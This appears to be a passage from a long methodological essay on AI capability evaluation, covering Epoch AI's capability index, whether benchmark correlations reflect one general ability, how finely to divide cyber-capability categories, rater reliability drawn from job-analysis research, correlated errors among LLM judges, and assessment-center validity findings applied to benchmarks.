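A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of .21 and .08. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models near its own level well, but much weaker models all score close to zero and much stronger ones close to 100.

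A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a value is meaningful only relative to other values. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of these intervals, as they do with IQ.

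The formula gives each model only one capability score, so the index cannot represent a model that is very good at mathematics and poor at everything else. Such a model may get a low score. Epoch AI looked for what the single number leaves out in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which applies principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to the underlying data. The first component captures about half the variation, and a second is on the border of statistical significance. Models high on the second component are good at operating computers and other multistep work but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

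Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Each index keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in its domain.

### Why one factor need not be one ability

A new car has better brakes, headlights and radio than a car from 1985. If someone scored cars from the past forty years on all three, one factor would probably explain most of the variation, because manufacturers kept improving all of them. Yet a mechanic can take out the radio without affecting the brakes.

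The same could be true of AI models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the main factor followed release date fairly closely. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with so few models the true drop could be zero. Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48. Both adjustments also remove some real differences in capability, since newer and larger models are more capable, but a substantial correlation remained after each.

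Kearns goes further and argues that including size in the analysis breaks up the dominant factor. In the thesis's preferred model, which includes size and rescales the scores, the two largest factors account for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. But a version with the same rescaling and without size produced almost the same factors (41 and 37 percent), so the rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

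Models also have more in common than people do. Krakauer notes that they learn from overlapping internet text, that each is meant to improve on earlier ones, and that developers work towards known benchmarks. Psychologists who test strangers don't have this problem, but they still disagree about whether the general factor in human intelligence is a real capacity or only a summary of many overlapping ones.

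Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

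Whether a test can be left out depends on why its scores correlate with those of another test. If chemistry and biology scores rise together because both depend on the same underlying ability, a high chemistry score would be a reasonable warning about biology, even for a model trained in an unusual way. If they rise together only because developers improve both, that warning would hold only while developers kept doing so. Training a model further in one area and seeing which other scores change would be a better way to tell these explanations apart than collecting more correlations.

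The results also depend on whom the sample includes. Factor analysis misses any ability that all the models or people in a sample have or lack. Most adults can solve visual puzzles that many models have failed, but would do little better than guessing on the graduate science questions those models answer well. Adding people to the spreadsheet would therefore weaken the single factor. New kinds of models might weaken it too. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after reasoning models appeared, although the later group had only four models.

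None of this shows that a model's abilities are separate. It does mean that evaluators should not merge two categories only because current models' scores on them rise together. (Prunty and colleagues merged 16 capabilities into eight for a different reason, that the same questions required them.)

### Choosing the grain by the decision

A more useful rule is to split a category only when its parts could lead to different decisions. The correlations help an evaluator judge how often the parts will differ, but not how much the differences matter.

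Cyber capability is a good test of the rule because the statistical case for a single category is so strong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explained 95 percent of the variation among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Ten models is a small sample, but suppose the result is right and two models have the same overall score. Model A is good at discovering unknown flaws but navigates poorly once inside a network. Model B discovers no new flaws but can use published ones to move through a network without help. A bank that fixes published flaws within hours has more to fear from someone using A, while a hospital with ten-year-old software has more to fear from someone using B.

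Such pairs may be rare at present. But a developer deciding on a release has to judge one particular model, and that model could be the exception, especially if its training concentrated on one part of the work. The appropriate grain also varies with the decision:

| Decision | Useful grain | Problem with a broader category |
|---|---|---|
| When to expect today's hacking ability in models anyone can download | One cyber score | General ability may spread at a different pace |
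| Whether a software company should speed up its repairs | Finding flaws in the kind of code it writes | A high score might come from cryptography puzzles |
| Whether to release a model to the public | Carrying out a whole intrusion, with the main stages scored separately | Success on separate exercises doesn't show that the model can combine them |
| Which requests a filter should block | Single steps, such as explaining a flaw or writing an attack | The filter would also stop people who are trying to repair the flaw |

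For the first decision, the government needs to know how far downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On the general index, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A government that relied on the general figure might expect downloadable models to gain the hacking ability up to three months too soon. The real difference may be smaller, because the two organizations used different methods.

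AISI tests models at two levels. The Decoder reports that it has 70 narrow tasks in vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, and that it also lets models act freely in simulated networks. The consulting firm Booz Allen similarly gives two scores in its Cyber Weapon Index, one for finding flaws in real software and one for how far a model gets through an intrusion, and then averages them. Models A and B could easily have the same average, so the bank and the hospital should both look at the separate scores.

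Splitting a category leaves fewer tasks in each part, so each result has a larger effect on the score. If AISI's 70 tasks were spread evenly, each of the four skill areas would have about 17, and one more success would raise a model's score in that area by about 6 points. Dividing each area again by the four levels of difficulty would leave four or five tasks in each group, and one lucky success could add 20 points or more. An evaluator who needs to make a decision at that level of detail has to write more tasks first.

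Evaluators can change how finely they divide the categories later if they label every task with the skill it tests, its difficulty and the stage of an attack it belongs to. They can then report one cyber score now and regroup the same results for a different decision.

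## Getting raters to agree

Before evaluators can regroup cyber tasks by skill, difficulty and stage of attack, someone has to label each task. If one expert labels a task hard and another would have labeled it easy, the regrouped scores depend partly on who did the labeling. Job analysts have the same problem when they ask people how much patience a job requires, and psychologists have worked out how to measure the disagreement and how many raters it takes to reduce it.

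### Consistency, agreement and panel size

Suppose two security experts rate the difficulty of three tasks from 1 to 5. One gives 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives 3, 4 and 5. Their ratings are perfectly consistent, because they put the tasks in the same order with the same gaps, but the experts disagree on every task's rating. Consistency is enough to identify the hardest task, but it isn't enough for a developer that adds safeguards to any model that can do a task rated 4, because the first expert rated no task above 3.

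A correlation measures consistency, while the percentage of identical ratings measures agreement. Because that percentage can be high by chance, kappa and a similar index, Krippendorff's alpha, correct for chance agreement. On both indices, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Averaging several people's ratings makes the result more reliable, since one person's quirks tend to cancel out another's. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

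reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. If r is .30, four raters give 1.2 / 1.9, or .63, and thirteen give 3.9 / 4.6, or .85. An analyst can also turn the formula around to find out how large a panel has to be:

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 4 raters | Average of 13 raters | Raters needed for .80 | Raters needed for .90 |
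|---|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .63 | .85 | 10 | 21 |
| .50 | .80 | .93 | 4 | 9 |
| .70 | .90 | .97 | 2 | 4 |

A reliability figure therefore means little without the number of raters. O*NET has eight trained analysts rate how much each occupation requires each of 52 abilities, and it reports a reliability of .95 for facilities managers. If that is the figure for the average of all eight, a single analyst would have a reliability of about .70, which is still good. But reliability is also higher when the things people rate are very different, and a rater needs little training to see that a facilities manager needs to understand speech more than to see in the dark.

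### When people agree about jobs

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) pooled 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Of these, 214 compared different raters, and the rest compared the same rater's answers at different times. Between raters, the average reliability was .77 for specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a water pick, and .61 for general activities, such as estimating quantities.

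These averages mix large surveys with small panels, so Dierdorff and Wilson also used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate what each study would have found with the same number of raters and items. For small panels with short lists, general activities came out slightly ahead:

| Size of the study | Tasks | General activities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 100 items | .31 | .38 |
| 5 raters, 200 items | .42 | .44 |
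| 15 raters, 100 items | .49 | .47 |
| 25 raters, 300 items | .73 | .65 |

This reversal would matter to AI evaluators, who often have only a few experts, but it is probably not a reason to prefer broad categories. Most of the task ratings came from job holders, while most of the ratings of general activities came from professional analysts. With five raters and 100 items, both groups rated tasks more reliably than general activities (.39 versus .29 for job holders, and .76 versus .39 for analysts). The overall reliability for tasks, .31, is also lower than that of each of the three rater groups it combines, which should be impossible for an average.

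The correction also changes which raters rank as more reliable. Before it, job holders looked more reliable than analysts on tasks (.77 to .63), apparently because so many job holders had taken part. After it, analysts lead, but their lead is uncertain because only ten of the task estimates came from analysts.

Voskuijl and van Sliedregt (2002) also found that analysts were the most reliable raters. Across the 91 coefficients they reviewed, reliability averaged .59 overall and .76 for analysts. Analysts with direct contact with the job reached .87, compared with .71 for those working from a written description. For other raters, such as students and job holders, neither contact with the job nor training made a significant difference. Scales with defined levels were more reliable than scales without them.

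Their average for tasks was only .29, far below Dierdorff and Wilson's .77. The gap may partly reflect that their figures, unlike Dierdorff and Wilson's, are for single raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one rater's reliability is .29, the average of eight raters' ratings has a reliability of about .77.

Dierdorff and Wilson left out ratings of human attributes, the closest thing in job analysis to a list of AI capabilities. *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings* (Dierdorff and Morgeson, 2009) included them. It analyzed importance ratings of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and traits by 47,137 job holders in more than 300 occupations. Ratings of vague, hard-to-observe items, such as traits, were less reliable, and more of their variation came from the quirks of individual raters. On this evidence, experts will agree more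 easily on whether a model can repair a given program than on how much "executive function" the repair requires.

However, *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* (2003), a Virginia Tech study of 38,041 people in 61 US federal occupations, found that abstractness made little difference to agreement, which was below acceptable levels in almost every case. The study's preferred explanation is that people with the same job title were doing different work. If so, they may all have been describing their own jobs correctly. Similarly, two experts who disagree about whether "AI" can draft a contract may be picturing different systems, such as a chatbot and an agent with access to a law firm's files. Adding experts would not resolve that disagreement until someone specified the system.

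### Experts with and without task statements

Generalizability analysis estimates how much each source of disagreement contributes to the variation in ratings, which a single reliability coefficient doesn't show. Suppose four people rate how important patience is for a receptionist and for an accountant. Some of the variation comes from the jobs, since receptionists may need more patience. This is the difference the employer wants to learn about. Some comes from raters who think patience matters in every job. The rest comes from chance and from raters who disagree about which job needs it more. An analyst can use these estimates to predict how reliable the ratings would be with a larger or smaller panel.

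Lievens and colleagues used this method in the three studies in which people sorted 67 competency cards. In the first, 39 graduate students rated three familiar jobs (accountant, executive secretary and sales manager). The researchers randomly assigned 13 students to read about a company's strategy, 13 to read task statements and 13 to read both. The other two studies took place at a specialty materials manufacturer, where each job had a panel of four: someone who did the job, a supervisor, a personnel specialist and a colleague who relied on the work.

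| Raters | What they read or knew | Variation due to raters | Variation due to jobs | Reliability with four raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Strategy | 22.2% | 12.9% | .49 |
| Students | Tasks | 21.6% | 14.0% | .51 |
| Students | Strategy and tasks | 18.9% | 16.8% | .52 |
| Experts, three jobs | Strategy | 15.8% | 19.3% | .62 |
| Experts, two other jobs | Strategy | 23.5% | 12.8% | .68 |
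| Experts, another two jobs | Strategy and tasks | 10.2% | 26.2% | .74 |

The differences between the groups of students were small enough to be due to chance. Lievens and colleagues suspect that the students relied more on shared stereotypes of these jobs than on what they had read. Task statements seemed to help the experts in the last study a great deal. The share of variation due to raters fell from 23.5 to 10.2 percent, and the share due to jobs doubled. The authors estimate that a panel without task statements would need at least six experts to be as reliable as four experts with them.

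Unfortunately, the experts with task statements rated different jobs from the experts without them, because the company didn't want its experts to spend time rating the same jobs twice. Lievens and colleagues compared a technical sales coordinator with a technical services manager, and a maintenance technician with a production supervisor. They argue that the jobs in each pair were comparable because they ended up sharing four of their ten most important competencies.

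Reliability for each job separately was .69 and .71 without task statements and .78 and .82 with them. But in the earlier company study, where every panel used the same method, reliability ranged from .61 for production operators to .85 for the management accountant. That range is wider than the gap between the two conditions, so the choice of jobs could account for the whole improvement. It is plausible that task statements help experts, and this fits Dierdorff and Morgeson's results, but the later study alone is weak evidence for it.

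The studies also don't show how much expertise helps. Experts who knew only the strategy had a lower rater share than the students in one study and a slightly higher one in the other. The rater share among the students reflects differences between individuals, but each job at the company had its own four experts, so the rater share there reflects differences between types of rater, such as supervisors and job holders.

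### Judgments behind AI scores

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test, but AI capability taxonomies still depend on people or models to judge how demanding a test item is, whether an AI system could do a piece of work, and whether its output is good enough.

The ADeLe rubrics, which place each benchmark question on scales from 0 to 5, are the best-documented case of rating demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports a check in which five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each of 18 rubrics, with three people independently rating each item. They met to discuss any item whose ratings were two or more levels apart, and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

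The paper measures agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. On this scale, ratings of 2, 3 and 3 give an r_WG of .89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give .66. The average before discussion was .83, above the customary minimum of .70, so the raters were typically within about a level of each other. Even a one-level difference is substantial, because by the rubrics' rule of thumb, roughly one person in ten can meet a level 2 demand and one in a hundred a level 3 demand. Raters who differ by one level therefore differ by a factor of ten in how rare they think the ability is.

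Agreement between GPT-4o and the people's final ratings was slightly higher, at .86. But GPT-4o had the advantage of being compared with ratings that had already been through discussion and a vote, so the higher figure doesn't show that it was a better rater than the humans. The human raters also knew the project as insiders, and outsiders applying the same rubrics might agree less. The raters' explanations for their own disagreements included unfamiliar English terms, gaps in their knowledge, cultural differences and tiredness.

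Changing the rater can alter a finding about one narrow category while leaving the broader finding largely intact. A later study, *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026), trained six small models on questions about dates and durations, and used demand ratings to see which capabilities improved. Knowledge improved more than quantitative or logical reasoning, and this was still largely true when Gemini rated the questions again. But the category with the biggest gain changed from everyday knowledge to knowledge of the social sciences.

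Experts have to guess more when they rate whether AI could do a task. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time workers need for each O*NET task without loss of quality. Much of the later research on jobs "exposed" to AI follows this pattern. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks, with at least two experts per task. Krippendorff's alpha was .539 for whether current AI could automate a task and .511 for how much human involvement the task would need. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least .667 even for tentative conclusions. The study also used extra reviews to keep each task's ratings close together, so the experts' initial agreement may have been even lower.

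Averaging more raters' scores can make up for some of this. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which scores O*NET task statements from 0 to 100, one coder had a reliability of .482 and the average of four had .788, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so raters may agree more on ordinary tasks.

Prunty and colleagues would rather ask people about their own work than ask experts about AI. They argue that people know their own work and its demands change slowly, whereas experts are poor at forecasting what an unfamiliar kind of system can do, and their forecasts go out of date quickly. This is a good reason to ask nurses about nursing, though they may still overlook demands they take for granted.

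For dangerous capabilities, the shortage of qualified raters is worse, and a high percentage of agreement can be misleading because alarming results are rare. Suppose two virologists read 100 of a model's answers and each marks five as seriously useful for making a weapon, with only two answers in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, but 92 of those are answers neither marked, and kappa is only .37. Averaging their ratings is also risky, because it can hide a disagreement worth investigating. For example, one virologist may have made vaccines and recognize a step that the other has only read about.

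Judging the quality of outputs adds problems that also arise in marking essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests 12 language models for two of these problems, severity and halo, using Brazilian students' essays that are scored separately on five competencies. Severity is a rater's general tendency to mark low or high. Halo is the tendency to let one impression affect every score, so that an essay with elegant sentences also gets high marks for its argument. A judge with a strong halo could make separate AI capabilities look like a single factor. GDPval's blind comparisons avoid severity, though a polished layout could still sway the graders.

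### When language models do the rating

Rating by hand is slow. The ADeLe raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric. At that pace, the 289,944 ratings that GPT-4o produced would have taken one person about 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

Models can be reasonable substitutes for human raters when people agree on what they are rating. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had sorted texts into categories. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was .61, and the alpha between each model and people was .47 to .64 for all but one model. In the other seven, the same models' alphas with people were only .29 to .44. Using a model doesn't fix a vague category, so evaluators should find out whether people can apply a rubric before they give it to a model.

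Prunty and colleagues dropped the two capabilities on which their language models disagreed, treating agreement between models as a sign that ratings are sound. But models can also agree because they make the same mistake. If two models rate any question containing a formula as requiring advanced mathematics, their ratings will correlate, and the Spearman-Brown formula will count that correlation as reliability.

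Asking the same model to rate an item again is the weakest check. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that, on its main test set, the ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the most consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

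Different models do better, but not by as much as their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. This made it possible to calculate how strongly the models' errors correlated, and from that the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

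effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of .391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the 1,000 questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, which is useful but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

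Kohli's human annotators provided 5.79 effective votes on the same questions. People had an advantage because the correct answer was defined as what most people had said, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But other panels have given similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at .53 within a model family and .34 between families. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one still outperformed each of its members.

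Two models from different families are therefore better than one, but with an error correlation of .34, they are equivalent to only about one and a half independent raters. The correlation could be higher or lower for ratings of cognitive demands, which have no answer key. To estimate it, evaluators need a sample of items that people have rated carefully, so some human rating is necessary however many models are on the panel.

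Human panels can share errors too. The students who rated an accountant's job from a common stereotype would have agreed with each other whether or not the stereotype was accurate, and job holders who all exaggerate the importance of their work will look reliable. But an employer can add a supervisor or a customer to the panel, who sees the job from another position, while most available language models have learned from much the same text.

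### A protocol for rating panels

The occupational research and the studies of language models suggest the following procedure for an AI capability taxonomy:

1. Define what the raters are judging. For an AI system, this includes its tools, the number of attempts it gets and the standard its work must meet. Each level of the scale should have a description and an example.
2. Choose people who know the material, and have at least four of them rate each item. Lievens and colleagues consider four the minimum for competency ratings. A panel on dangerous capabilities should include someone with practical experience of each step in the threat model.
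3. Train the panel on practice items that will not count. Voskuijl and van Sliedregt's results are a warning not to expect too much from training itself, but the discussion will show which parts of the rubric people read differently, and the evaluators can then rewrite them.
4. Run a pilot in which every rater rates every item, perhaps 50 per category as in the ADeLe check. Calculate the reliability of a single rater and use the Spearman-Brown formula to set the size of the full panel. If one rater's reliability is .48, for example, the panel needs five people to reach .80.
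5. Have the panel rate independently and save those ratings before anyone discusses them. Agreement after a meeting partly reflects who argued most persuasively.
6. If language models will do most of the rating, include several families in the pilot and compare them with the human panel. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying the prompts as well and checking how the result changes when each judge is left out. Report the number of effective votes along with the number of models.

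If single-rater reliability in the pilot is very low, adding raters is usually the wrong fix. Twenty-one raters can raise a reliability of .30 to .90, but their average may combine different interpretations of a poorly defined category. Splitting the category or rewriting its description takes less work and gives a result that readers can interpret.

Evaluators should publish the number of raters and their backgrounds, the reliability of one rater and of the whole panel, and an index of agreement that corrects for chance. They should report these for each category, because an average can hide a weak one. ADeLe's average of .83 includes .91 for the natural sciences and .70 for the social sciences and humanities. If a rating affects a decision about releasing a model, evaluators should also report how many experts dissented and, if it is safe to publish, why.

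## Checking that a score measures the capability it is named after

Raters can agree with each other and still be rating the wrong thing. Work psychologists met this problem in assessment centers, which employers use to measure competencies, and have argued for about seventy years over what the ratings measure. AI evaluators can test their benchmarks for the same problem.

### Inside an assessment center

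An assessment center is a set of job simulations in which trained assessors rate candidates on competencies such as communication and planning. Candidates for a management job might discuss a budget in a group without a leader, work through a manager's backlog of letters (the in-basket exercise), and calm an angry customer played by an actor. Assessors give their ratings after each exercise, and the employer usually averages a candidate's communication ratings from all the exercises into one communication score.

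Dewberry (2024), in *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, traces assessment centers to the German armed forces of the late 1920s. Officer candidates had to direct soldiers in tasks such as making a coat hanger out of wire. They also had to pull on an electrified spring while a hidden camera photographed their faces. During the Second World War, the US Office of Strategic Services used similar exercises to choose spies and saboteurs. In one, the candidate had to build a small structure while stooges criticized and undermined him.

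The military psychologists combined everything they saw into a picture of the whole person. Companies later wanted a separate score for each competency, which is harder to get, so that they could promote people with good judgment or send poor communicators on a course.

### The multitrait-multimethod test

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check such scores. It requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. In an assessment center, the traits are the competencies and the methods are the exercises. This table shows invented correlations between four ratings of the same candidates:

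| | Communication, discussion | Planning, discussion | Communication, in-basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, discussion | .60 | | |
| Communication, in-basket | .25 | .20 | |
| Planning, in-basket | .20 | .25 | .60 |

The two communication ratings correlate at only .25, so a candidate who communicates well in the discussion may communicate badly in the in-basket exercise. The two ratings from the discussion correlate at .60, although they are supposed to measure different competencies. Ratings that share neither a competency nor an exercise correlate at .20, so sharing an exercise triples the correlation and sharing a competency barely raises it.

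If the ratings measured stable competencies, the correlations in the .60s and the .25s would be swapped. High correlations between different measures of the same trait are evidence of convergent validity, and low correlations between measures of different traits are evidence of discriminant validity. The ratings in the table have little of either, a pattern psychologists call the exercise effect.

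### Evidence for the exercise effect

In 1982 Paul Sackett and George Dreher factor-analyzed the ratings from three real assessment centers. They found a factor for each exercise but none for the competencies. Critics objected that the analysis was inappropriate and the three centers were unrepresentative, but *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* found that exercise factors also dominated in two new sets of ratings and in three studies by other researchers.

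The main result in the other direction came from Filip Lievens and James Conway, who reviewed 34 sets of ratings in 2001 and found that competencies and exercises each accounted for 34 percent of the variation. They later joined Lance, Lambert and colleagues (2004) in a reanalysis, *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components*, that overturned this finding. They traced the error to a statistical assumption that performance in one exercise is unrelated to performance in another. People who do well in one exercise tend to do fairly well in the next, perhaps because they are bright or experienced. Because of the assumption, the 2001 analysis counted this tendency as evidence of competencies.

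Lance and colleagues fitted a model to 20 of the 39 sets of ratings they had by then. The model had a factor for each exercise, allowed those factors to correlate, and added one factor that affected every rating. Exercises accounted for an average of 52 percent of the variation and the shared factor for 14 percent. They call the 14 percent "dimension" variance ("dimension" is the academic name for a competency), but the shared factor is closer to a measure of how well someone did overall, because a factor common to every rating can't distinguish a good communicator from a good planner.

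A model with separate factors for several competencies gave usable results in only two of the 39 sets. In those two, competencies accounted for about half the variation and exercises for a quarter. The failures in the other 37 could mean that the ratings contained no distinct competencies, or that the statistics were bad at finding them. *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) cites a simulation that supports the second explanation. The model with one shared factor often appeared correct even when the simulated data came from several competencies.

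Dewberry thinks newer studies have settled the matter. They use generalizability analysis, as Lievens and colleagues did with the competency cards. Five of the nine studies had technical flaws, so Dewberry relies on the other four. Those four covered applicants for retail and customer service jobs in New Zealand, future supervisors in a US government organization, future senior managers in Southeast Asia, and police officers seeking promotion in Britain. The largest was the police study, *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, 2022), with 2,917 candidates.

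For competency scores averaged across exercises, the usual kind, the four studies attributed the variation to these sources:

| Source of variation | Share | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | A third to a half | A candidate does well on everything |
| Exercises | A quarter to a third | A candidate does well in the role play on every competency |
| Competencies within particular exercises | 2, 9 and 15 percent (one study did not estimate it) | A candidate communicates well in the role play only |
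| Competencies | 1 to 2 percent | A candidate communicates well in every exercise |

These results are hard to blame on poor rating. Each assessor in the US government center had 32 hours of training. Reliability was .76 with one assessor and .87 with two, which would satisfy most panels that rate AI tasks. The assessors agreed with each other, but their agreement almost entirely reflected something other than the competency they were meant to rate.

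The effect in the third row of the table may partly reflect competencies. A competency might appear only in exercises that call for it, just as a strong extravert may be talkative at a party and quiet at a funeral. Dewberry suspects that the effect is instead a side effect of how assessment centers are designed. Many centers rate each competency in only some of the exercises, so a candidate who does well in one exercise gets higher scores on the competencies rated there but not on the others. If this is right, the effect should disappear when assessors rate every competency in every exercise.

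### In defense of competencies

Dewberry describes the conclusion as "beyond reasonable doubt" in his subtitle. That seems a little strong for four studies, two of which he co-wrote. Several findings count in favor of competencies.

Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions*, pooled 48 samples. Tests of mental ability and personality together explained 20 percent of the variation in supervisors' ratings of job performance, and adding seven competency scores raised this to 30 percent. Six of the seven each contributed something the others did not, which is hard to explain if they all measure the same thing. Dewberry replies that such scores are averages across exercises, so they also reflect overall performance and performance in each exercise, and these may be what predicts success. If communication and planning scores come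 from partly different exercises, each could improve the prediction without measuring the competency it is named after. The results of Meriac and colleagues are therefore good evidence that assessment centers are useful, but they do little to explain why.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that employers have been using too many narrow competencies. Assessors may be unable to tell "analysis" from "judgment", but they might still distinguish both from dealing with people. In four samples, the researchers grouped the original competencies into three broad ones, such as administrative, interpersonal and leadership skills. A model that included these broad competencies fit the ratings better than one with only exercises and overall performance. The broad competencies also improved predictions of salary growth in one of the samples, which covered 88 people at a utility company.

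The estimates now differ widely:

| | Competencies | Exercises | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lievens and Conway, 2001 | 34% | 34% | Not estimated |
| Lance and colleagues, 2004 | Not estimated separately | 52% | 14% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2011 | 13% | 41% | 14% |
| Four studies reviewed by Dewberry, 2024 | 1–2% | 25–33% | 33–50% |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because it describes averages across exercises and the others describe single ratings. Averaging evens out a candidate's good and bad exercises, so it should make the competencies' share larger. Their share is still only 1 to 2 percent, which is a serious problem for their defenders. Brian Hoffman also co-wrote the US government study, which used competencies much like the broad ones and still found that their share was close to zero.

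*More than a mirage* (Guenole, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2013) is the clearest exception. Guenole and colleagues studied 1,205 Fortune 500 executives at centers meant to develop leaders, not to select them, and found more variation due to competencies than to exercises. The organizers had formally examined the assessors to make sure they shared the same standards, which is stricter than only training them. However, the study used confirmatory factor analysis, which Dewberry criticizes for mixing the effect of competencies with other effects.

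The exercise effect is well established, but how much competencies add to it is less certain. An employer that believes its own assessment center is an exception can check using only the ratings it already has.

### Why scores follow the exercise

Halo within each exercise could produce this pattern. So could candidates who really do well in some exercises and badly in others.

Lievens tested this with 26 work psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students, who rated candidates' performances. Some candidates behaved consistently across exercises and others did not, and some had clear strengths and weaknesses while others were good or bad at everything. The ratings showed convergent and discriminant validity only for candidates who behaved consistently and had clear strengths and weaknesses, and only when psychologists or managers did the rating. Lance and colleagues conclude that experienced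 assessors mostly rate what they see, but few real candidates are consistently good at one competency and poor at another.

On this view, the ratings are accurate but the scores are misnamed. Someone told she has "weak communication skills" may only have handled one angry customer badly. Lance and colleagues would treat each exercise as a sample of the job and tell her which steps she missed. They would also stop redesigning assessment centers to make competencies appear in the ratings, since two decades of attempts had made little difference.

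### Running the test on AI benchmarks

For an AI system, the capability corresponds to the competency, and the benchmark, including its question format and scoring method, corresponds to the exercise. The test is then whether scores for one capability from two benchmarks agree better than scores for two capabilities from one benchmark.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest to running this check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with the concept its builders meant to measure. Seventeen covered four capabilities (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly identical scores and compared how the rest ranked the models.

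Except for summarization, benchmarks of the same capability ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks of different capabilities did. Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, a program should predict a model's answers better when it estimates a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate estimates raised accuracy by .011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by .016 for two reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge benchmarks.

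Their bias results most resemble the table of invented correlations, because several bias benchmarks have separate versions for gender and race. If a gender score measured gender bias, it should agree with the gender scores from other benchmarks, but it agreed better with the race score from the same benchmark. This is the exercise effect, though these benchmarks test a tendency rather than a capability.

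Scoring methods had a similar influence. Desai and colleagues tested whether sharing a concept or sharing a format (multiple choice, short answers with an exact key, or free answers graded by a language model) predicted how closely pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree. Sharing a format had twice the effect of sharing a concept, .275 against .138. When they classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the effect of format rose to .526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Builders don't choose formats at random, so other features of the benchmarks could account for some of the apparent effect of format.

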